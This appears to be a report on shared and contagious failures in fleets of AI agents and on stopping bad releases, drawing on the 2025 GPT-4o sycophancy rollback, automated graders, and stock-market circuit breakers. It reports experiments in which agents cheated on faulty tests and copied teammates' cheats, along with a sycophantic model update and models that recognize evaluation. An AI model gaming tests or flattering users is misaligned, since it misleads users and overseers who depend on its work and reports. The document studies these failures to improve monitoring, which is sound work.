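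The result follows almost immediately from the assumptions. Averaging over many agents cancels out only the independent part of the risk, and the model assumes that the shared fault affects every agent. Lenders have long used the same mathematics for loans that all go bad in a recession. The theorem therefore doesn't show that real fleets have large shared faults, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative. They also point out that a company may have seen one fleet-wide failure in its history, or none, so the most important number is the hardest to estimate. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on that number, is that a company should record which model, prompts, tools and credentials each agent relies on, and should not treat fleet size as protection against faults in any of them.

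Failure can also spread from one agent to another, for example through shared passwords or files. Here the key quantity is the branching ratio:

branching ratio = agents each one can affect × chance of passing the failure on

If each agent can affect four others and passes a failure on 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.8, and one failure leads to about five in total, however large the fleet. At 30%, the ratio is 1.2. The failure may still die out early, but if it takes hold, it reaches 31% of the fleet. At a ratio of 2, it reaches 80%.

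The threshold is exactly 1 because the modeled fleet is very large and randomly connected. Nagaraj and Lee expect real fleets to have a threshold too, but not necessarily at 1. They add a second route, in which one agent persuades another to do something harmful without breaking into anything. If the technical route has a ratio of 0.8 and persuasion has a ratio of 0.4, the total is 1.2, so a fleet that passed a technical audit could still be above the threshold. Adding the ratios assumes that a persuaded agent goes on to spread the failure by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the overall ratio is the larger of the two, 0.8, and this fleet is below the threshold.

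### Cheating that spreads between agents

Nagaraj and Lee treat the chance of passing a failure on as a given. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured something close to it in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain why if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

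Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check had marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases, so testing one agent alone would have missed the problem.

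Results varied widely among other models. When the record contained one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials. It reported the faulty test in all of them and never copied a cheat.

In one experiment, cheating spread between agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. A hard limit could fail in the same way if it blocks a harmful action but leaves the attempt where other agents can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would help.

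Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the agents free to choose, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had, so copying does not explain all of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Part of the rise may have come from many copies of one model reacting alike to the same faulty test. A company that saw only the total amount of cheating could not tell this shared cause from contagion, a difficulty Nagaraj and Lee also describe. It would need to tell them apart because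 separating the agents stops only contagion.

The experiments are strong evidence that bad behavior can spread between agents, but weaker evidence about how often it does in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and honest work could never pass, which gave agents more reason to cheat than they would have in most jobs. The effect also varied by task. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

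### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using models from several developers protects a company from shared failures only to the extent that those models fail at different times and on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 models. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

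Later measurements with newer models agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three supply about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families supplied about as much evidence as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

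Suppose half the purchasing agents run on one model and half on another, and each model has a 1% chance per month of a fault that affects all its copies. If the faults are independent, both halves fail together an average of once in 10,000 months. If the faults have a correlation of 0.56, both halves fail together about once in 180 months, which is not much better than once in 100 months if all the agents ran on a single model.

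That calculation is probably too pessimistic for some faults. The studies measured errors on difficult questions, and models may share those because they learned from similar data. A bad update or an outage usually comes from one developer, so a second developer's model is a good defense. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines AI agents from an insurer's point of view, lists dependence on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure. But if users in crisis receive dangerous advice because the subject is hard, another company's model may well give them the same advice.

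Software engineers tried a similar remedy decades before language models, by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers worked independently, but their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and ran each on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even though different models had written them in different programming languages.

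Voting among three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program, and voting did much less to correct the mistake that many programs shared.

Mixing models can also mean using worse ones. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. But the strongest pair of models was right 97% of the time, while the best single model was right 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models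 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%.

The greatest variety may come from models of different strengths. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models that anyone can download to six leading ones, the group's independent evidence rose from 1.9 models' worth to 3.8. The vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own. This suggests using a weaker model to flag cases for review, without giving it an equal vote.

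Even agents that all run different models could share a risk. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents follow one another more closely when conditions are bad, their losses rise together even if they have no fault in common. They conjecture that AI agents behave this way, but nobody has tested it. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did.

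### Limiting the whole fleet

A cap on combined activity works even if no one knows how correlated the failures are. Suppose each of 1,000 purchasing agents may spend up to $1,000 a month but usually spends $100, for a normal total of $100,000. If a fault makes every agent spend its full allowance, a fleet-wide cap of $150,000 holds total spending to that amount instead of $1 million. Ten independent failures would add $9,000 to normal spending, so they would not trigger the cap.

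The cap has drawbacks. It can block legitimate spending when all the agents need to buy more at once, as they may in December. Every agent must check a common total before each purchase, so if the program that keeps the total breaks down, all of them stop. A faulty minority can also use up money the other agents need. If 100 faulty agents spend their full $1,000 each, they and the 900 healthy ones would together need $190,000, and the healthy ones would be unable to finish their work. The company could give each group of agents its own share of the total, though some groups might then run out while others had money to spare.

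Someone must also have authority over all the agents. A company can impose a cap on its own fleet, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that no single company can impose one on every agent when agents from several organizations share an environment. A marketplace operator could set a common limit, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. On the open internet, there may be no one with that authority.

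The company could instead run different versions in different groups. Suppose it divides the thousand agents into ten groups, each with its own version and an independent 1% chance of failure. Each failure would cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, but the chance that at least one group fails in a month would rise to nearly 10%. The expected loss would still be $10,000. This arrangement is better for a company that could survive losing $100,000 but not $1 million. However, versions of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, and Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt made almost no difference. Groups that stay on an old version also miss the safety fixes in the next one.

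Separating the agents slows contagion. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a failure that would reach 80% of a connected fleet reaches only 10% if the company divides the fleet into eight isolated groups. This assumes the failure starts in one group, and an attacker who can start it in all eight still reaches 80%. The groups must also be unable to message one another, because agents that don't share passwords can still persuade each other.

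Vaid's results suggest that limiting what agents pass on can help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. But such limits also block useful messages. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12%, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. The timing of warnings also matters. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

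### What identical copies make easier

Using one model everywhere also makes faults easier to find and fix. If all copies are identical, a canary release tests the same model everyone else will receive. In the running example, 100,000 conversations are enough to detect the assistant's faulty version. If the developer ran ten different versions, each would need its own 100,000 conversations for an equally reliable test, and good results for one would be weak evidence about the others.

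Once the developer finds a fault, a single rollback or repair can reach every copy. In a fleet that mixes models from several developers, each may have to find and fix its own version of the problem, and some may take longer.

A canary gives much less evidence about faults triggered by events that affect all copies at once, such as a market crash or a new method of attack, than about faults that occur independently. Suppose 100 agents run for 30 days without failing. If failures are independent, that is 3,000 trials, and by the rule of three the failure rate is unlikely to exceed 0.1% per agent per day. If the same events would make every copy fail, there have been only 30 trials, and the chance of a fleet-wide failure could still be as high as about 10% a day. Testing 1,000 agents over the same month would not lower that figure. The developer would have to test for longer, or simulate crashes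 and attacks that an ordinary month might not include.

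## Choosing a signal that can trigger a stop

A circuit breaker works only if its trip signal, the measured quantity that sets it off, reflects the harm it is meant to stop. The crashes in the CrowdStrike case were hard to miss, but when an assistant gives bad advice, the metrics its developer already collects may even improve.

A usable trip signal is one that the developer measures continuously and that arrives soon after the harm. Staff must also be able to trace a change in the signal to the version on trial. For example, a rise in "page not found" errors might mean that a new release has lost a page, but Google points out that it might also mean that somebody posted a broken link on a popular forum. Staff must also agree beforehand on the threshold for a stop. Knight Capital had no threshold for the warning emails that its staff left unread.

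The last condition is that the signal stays informative when the system is optimized. It may not if the system is optimized for the signal itself, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Server errors usually stay informative because nobody trains a web server to hide its errors. But a model trained to earn high ratings can learn to earn them without helping people more, and its ratings can then no longer be used to detect problems.

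| Signal | Continuous? | Delay after harm | Traceable to a version? | Agreed threshold? | Informative under optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | Yes | Seconds | Rarely, as many things move prices | Yes, on exchanges | Partly, as traders can move it |
| Server errors | Yes | Seconds | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| User ratings | Yes, but few users rate | Minutes | Yes | Seldom | No, if they also train the model |
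| Complaints | Yes, but sparse | Hours to months | Sometimes | Seldom | Partly, as flattered users complain less |
| Automated graders | Yes | Minutes to hours | Yes | Possible | Only if kept out of training |
| Expert judgment | No | Can come before release | Yes | No | Usually |

No signal in the table meets all five conditions for an assistant's bad advice. Server errors come closest, but they don't measure it.

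### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

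The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for model behavior discouraged it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that they were more likely to come back daily.

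Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, their testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but they agree that OpenAI had one and went ahead because the user data looked good.

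The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, because this would reduce the harm faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

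OpenAI had run a canary, but its signal favored the worse version. The company had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by those ratings, so the test had the same flaw as the training. A bigger test would only have made the misleading result more convincing. If users prefer a flattering version 52% of the time, 1,000 comparisons might not distinguish that preference from chance, but a million would.

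It is less certain that the new reward caused the sycophancy. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified it, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's staff blamed the problem on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Either way, the A/B test would have been a poor safeguard because it did not measure sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in its rollback, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it because an older one would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Comparing a canary with that version could have revealed only the increase in flattery.

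OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and said it would consider an extra trial phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good.

### What user approval can miss

Experiments suggest that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, though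 they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

Approval does not always rise with flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. When challenged, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the default version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then used the assistants to discuss policy or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the most sycophantic version no higher than the default. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed a small difference. Still, a satisfaction score that barely moves when accuracy falls from 59.6% to 8.7% is useless as a trip signal for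 accuracy.

Ratings from real use can reveal harms that people recognize within the conversation, but probably not others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave above-average approval to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the advice and, often, said they regretted it. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

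### Complaints and the harms nobody reports

Complaints have an advantage over ratings because developers seldom train models directly to reduce complaints. In April 2025, complaints exposed a model update's flattery within days, after the A/B test had missed it. But that flattery was easy to mock and annoyed a great many people at once, so complaints may be slower to expose a less obvious problem.

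Most users give no feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers using an AI coding assistant and found ratings on only 0.6% of turns. They also used a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in what the developers typed next. It found some in about 8% of turns, and its labels matched human ones 75% of the time. This is an easy way to get more evidence, but like ratings, it measures how users feel, not whether the answer was right.

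Medicine has documented underreporting for longer. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites an estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of adverse drug reactions. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% were reported to the national monitoring program.

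Suppose, then, that users of the assistant in the running example report one harm in ten. In a 1% canary, the faulty version harms 10 people a day but draws an average of only 1 report, compared with 0.1 for the old version. If the developer stops the release at two reports in a day, its chance of catching the faulty version on any given day is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1) ≈ 0.26

The rule takes 3.8 days on average to stop the faulty version, which has harmed 38 people by then. Stopping at a single report would raise the daily chance of stopping the faulty version to 63%, but would also stop a good version about once every ten days.

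The reporting rate may also differ between versions. If the new version is so reassuring that its users report only one harm in 100, its 10 daily harms produce an average of 0.1 reports a day, the same as the old version's one daily harm. The developer would see no difference in reports between the two versions, however long it waited.

Complaints can also be hard to trace to a cause. In early 2026, users said that Anthropic's coding tool had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three separate changes, which affected different users at different times and together looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company at first had trouble telling the reports from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the faults. The company credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the faults possible to find.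 A count of complaints might have triggered an alarm earlier, but it would not have shown which change to reverse. Privacy can also make faults harder to trace, as Anthropic acknowledged after an earlier set of faults (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Adding up evidence over several days

Stopping at two reports in a day wastes information, because one report on each of four consecutive days never triggers it. Sequential tests carry evidence forward. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. For the assistant, the developer could update a score every day:

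new score = old score + reports − 0.5, or 0 if the result is negative

The daily deduction of 0.5 lies between the two averages, 0.1 and 1. A good version's score therefore keeps falling back to zero, while the faulty version's rises by about half a point a day. Four days with one report each bring it to 2. The threshold sets the balance between speed and false alarms:

| Rule | Average days to stop the faulty version | People harmed by then | Average days between false alarms |
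|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports in one day | 3.8 | 38 | 214 |
| Score of 1 | 2.8 | 28 | 82 |
| Score of 2 | 4.4 | 44 | 890 |
| Score of 3 | 6.4 | 64 | 11,600 |

Compared with the daily rule, a threshold of 2 takes about half a day longer but stops good versions only a quarter as often. A threshold of 3 is hard to justify here, because it would let the faulty version harm another 20 people, and a threshold of 2 already has only about a 1% chance of stopping a good version in a ten-day canary. To catch smaller faults, the developer would have to deduct less each day and wait longer. A version twice as harmful as the old one produces 0.2 reports a day, so with the current deduction its score also keeps returning to zero.

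Developers sometimes repeat an ordinary statistical test until it finds something, hoping to get a result faster. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that engineers at Netflix did this with canaries. The test's stated error rate holds only if people use it once. If that rate is 5% and they run the test ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. The paper's sequential tests keep the total chance of a false alarm at the chosen level however often anyone looks. They also compare whole distributions, since an average can hide a badly served minority.

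CUSUM requires the developer to know the normal rate of reports, which can change. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) avoids the need for a known rate with a sequential test that compares the canary's count with the control's. If the canary has 1% of users and the new version is no worse, about 1% of reports should come from the canary. The faulty version would raise that share to about 9%.

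### Automated graders

A second language model can read conversations and flag flattery or bad medical advice, which counters don't record. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophantic responses were less common than with GPT-4o in early A/B tests on live traffic, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes a test for emotional reliance. Either measure could in principle trigger a stop.

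Graders are most accurate on narrow questions. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether answers matched a known unsafe answer. It agreed with two human reviewers on 95% and 96% of examples, almost as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. On the broader question of whether claims in ChatGPT's answers were true, OpenAI's grader agreed with people 75% of the time, though OpenAI found that the grader was right more often than the people when the two disagreed.

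Graders also differ in the kind of error they make. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, in Fanar's case by as much as 20 to 1, while another grader did the reverse. A developer who swapped one grader for another could see the apparent harm rate change overnight. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports such a change at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. An automatic stop would have shut down a healthy product. Grading the canary and the control with the same model at the same time prevents such false alarms, because both scores fall together.

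False alarms are the main obstacle when harm is rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of the assistant's harms but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a 1% canary, it flags about 1,000 harmless conversations a day, plus 9 harms if the version is faulty or about 1 if it is good. The daily number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 30. The faulty version's extra flags would take about 140 days to reach three standard deviations of the accumulated count, a common test for ruling out chance.

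MagicSchool had this problem. Its graders flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The company then counted a failure only if several runs of the same grader all agreed, chose the best model for each type of failure, and told the graders to pass borderline cases. The share of genuine flags rose from 0.6% to 49%, and the typical grader now flags 0.04% of benchmark cases. At that rate, the assistant's canary would produce 40 false flags a day, and the excess would reach three standard deviations in about six days.

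People could shorten this further by reading the flagged conversations. Reading fifty a day takes a few hours, and if reviewers recognize the harms, they will confirm about 9 a day for the faulty version and 1 for a good one. Stopping at five confirmed harms would then catch the fault within a day about 95% of the time. Combining a grader with human review would therefore work almost as well as learning of every harm, while requiring people to read only a small fraction of the conversations.

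The 90% is the weakest part of this calculation. MagicSchool's graders caught all 570 severe failures in a test set, but its staff had kept only unambiguous cases, and the assistant's harms may be subtler. Combining different kinds of check can help, because one can catch failures that another misses. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of medical AI agents. A majority vote of language models caught 87% of the faults, a set of fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%.

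A grader can also fail as user ratings did in 2025. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to reduce sycophancy, but a model trained against a grader may learn forms of sycophancy that the grader doesn't detect, which would make that grader a poor trigger for a stop. Developers should keep at least one grader out of training and use it only for monitoring. Recent models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated, so signals from tests are weaker evidence than signals from ordinary use.

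### Stopping a release on human judgment

A developer can stop a release based on testers' judgment alone. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update even though it did well on every measurement, and they could have delayed the launch if they'd had the authority to block it. People can object to faults that a trip signal would miss because nobody thought to measure them.

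One case doesn't show how reliable such objections are. The testers became famous because they were right, and OpenAI has not published how often they had doubts about updates that turned out well. But objections can be worth heeding even if most are mistaken. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are as harmful as the assistant's faulty version, and testers object to 4 of those 5 and to 10 of the 95 good ones. Fewer than a third of their objections are justified. Blocking all 14 updates would still prevent about 14,400 extra harms, at 3,600 for each faulty version, but would delay ten good updates while staff investigate. That delay seems worth accepting unless the good updates contain urgent safety fixes.

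The testers' authority has to withstand commercial pressure, which is greatest when users love the new version. An objection should therefore block the launch by default, so that whoever overrules the testers has to give reasons. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals partly meets this need. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 shows that it will hold back a model over its behavior, but in that case it had test results and did not have to rely on an impression.

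Human judgment is much less useful once a system is running. Testers can spend days with a model before launch, but they can't read 10 million conversations a day or react within seconds, as a trading system requires.

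## Setting an automatic halt: the record of trading markets

When a system moves too fast for people to judge it, someone has to choose a threshold in advance and let software stop the system when it crosses that threshold. American stock exchanges have done this since 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The exchanges have revised their rules several times, most heavily after a crash in 2010 that lasted about half an hour.

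### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, with prices already falling, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. In a joint report, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, blamed this sale for setting off the crash. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

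The program used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb, but volume proved a poor measure. For nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales. They then sold aggressively for three minutes, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Soon these traders were mostly trading contracts among themselves, so volume stayed high even though few investors wanted to keep the contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000.

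At 2:45:28, software at CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. The software is meant to prevent cascades of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Duffy (2010), then CME's executive chairman, told the Senate that trading resumed at 1,056.75 and the price rose by more than 40 points, about 4%, within three minutes.

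The fund manager's program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, and finished at 2:51 while prices were rising. The market could evidently absorb sales of that size once buyers returned, and the pause gave them time to return. This is only one case, and because the pause came at the day's lowest price, prices might have rebounded somewhat without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought that the pause had worked well, but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

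The pause covered only futures, and shares kept falling. The Dow reached its low at 2:47, according to SEC testimony, 9.16% below the previous day's close. A market-wide halt existed, but it required a 10% fall. About one security in seven dropped more than 10% below its 2:40 price, and some traded for a penny. Exchanges later canceled trades in 286 securities, but only those at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 level, so investors who had sold at half price got no relief.

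### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt in any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Such a halt comes only after people have traded at bad prices. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes its replacement, limit up-limit down, approved in May 2012. It sets a band around each stock's average price over the past five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. The band is a hard limit on price, and the pause is a circuit breaker for moves that are more than a momentary error.

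A large enough fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close triggers a market-wide halt. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advice from large trading firms, describes the procedure. Software checks the index every second. At a fall of 7%, all US stocks and the options on them stop trading for 15 minutes. At 13% they stop for another 15 minutes, and at 20% for the rest of the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m. To restart trading in a stock, the exchange that lists it holds an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and finds one price for them. Other exchanges resume trading it only after the auction.

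The thresholds took decades to settle. In 1988 the exchanges set them at drops of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but when the halt first tripped, on October 27, 1997, a 350-point drop was only 4.54%. The market had fallen by at least that large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow fell another 200 points and trading stopped for the day. SEC staff found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The exchanges then moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high to trigger a halt during the Flash Crash, and adopted the present levels afterward.

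### Halts in 2015, 2016 and 2020

On August 24, 2015, after Asian shares fell, price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts. By the SEC's count, reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) counts 302 ETFs, about a fifth of those listed in the US, whose prices moved far enough to trigger a halt.

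Safeguards in one part of the market had caused trouble in another. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's precautions kept nearly half of the shares in the baskets from trading at the open. Traders could no longer tell what the funds were worth, and fund prices fell freely. Restarting trading was also difficult. According to ICI, the fund industry's trade association, some halts came within a minute of a security's opening or reopening. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that limits on reopening auction prices slowed the rebound.

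In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on January 4 and January 7, and the regulator suspended it that evening. The economist Hui Chen, quoted by MIT Sloan, called it "clearly not a successful experiment" and asked whether a different design could have prevented the failure.

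The American market-wide halt tripped four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the halts mostly worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped on time each day, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began, and CME stopped its futures trading manually, about a minute late, after hearing about the halt on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during that delay.

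It is less clear that the halts calmed investors. The index fell further after each one. The Working Group points out that after trading resumed, second-to-second price swings subsided to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. But prices are usually most volatile at the opening, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of it, so the swings would probably have subsided anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares stocks more carefully and finds that swings and trading costs rose immediately after reopening. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges is more favorable in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, but it represents the companies that run the halts.

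Chen doubts that the market needed so many pauses during what he calls "a major fundamental shock". In 2010 a pause let buyers correct a wrong price. But a price threshold also triggers pauses when prices fall because of real news about the economy, as much of the 2020 fall did, and a pause cannot correct that kind of fall.

### The magnet effect

In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare some crashes to bank runs because each investor sells for fear that others will sell first. A halt can interrupt this selling. But investors who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins and so bring it on sooner, which economists call the magnet effect.

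Suppose the market is down 6% and some investors plan to sell shares in six equal parts over the next hour. Each part lowers the market by 0.2 percentage points until new buyers arrive. If the investors keep to that plan, buyers arrive between sales and the market is down about 6.2% at its lowest. If they fear a halt at 7% and sell everything at once, the market is down 7.2% and the halt begins.

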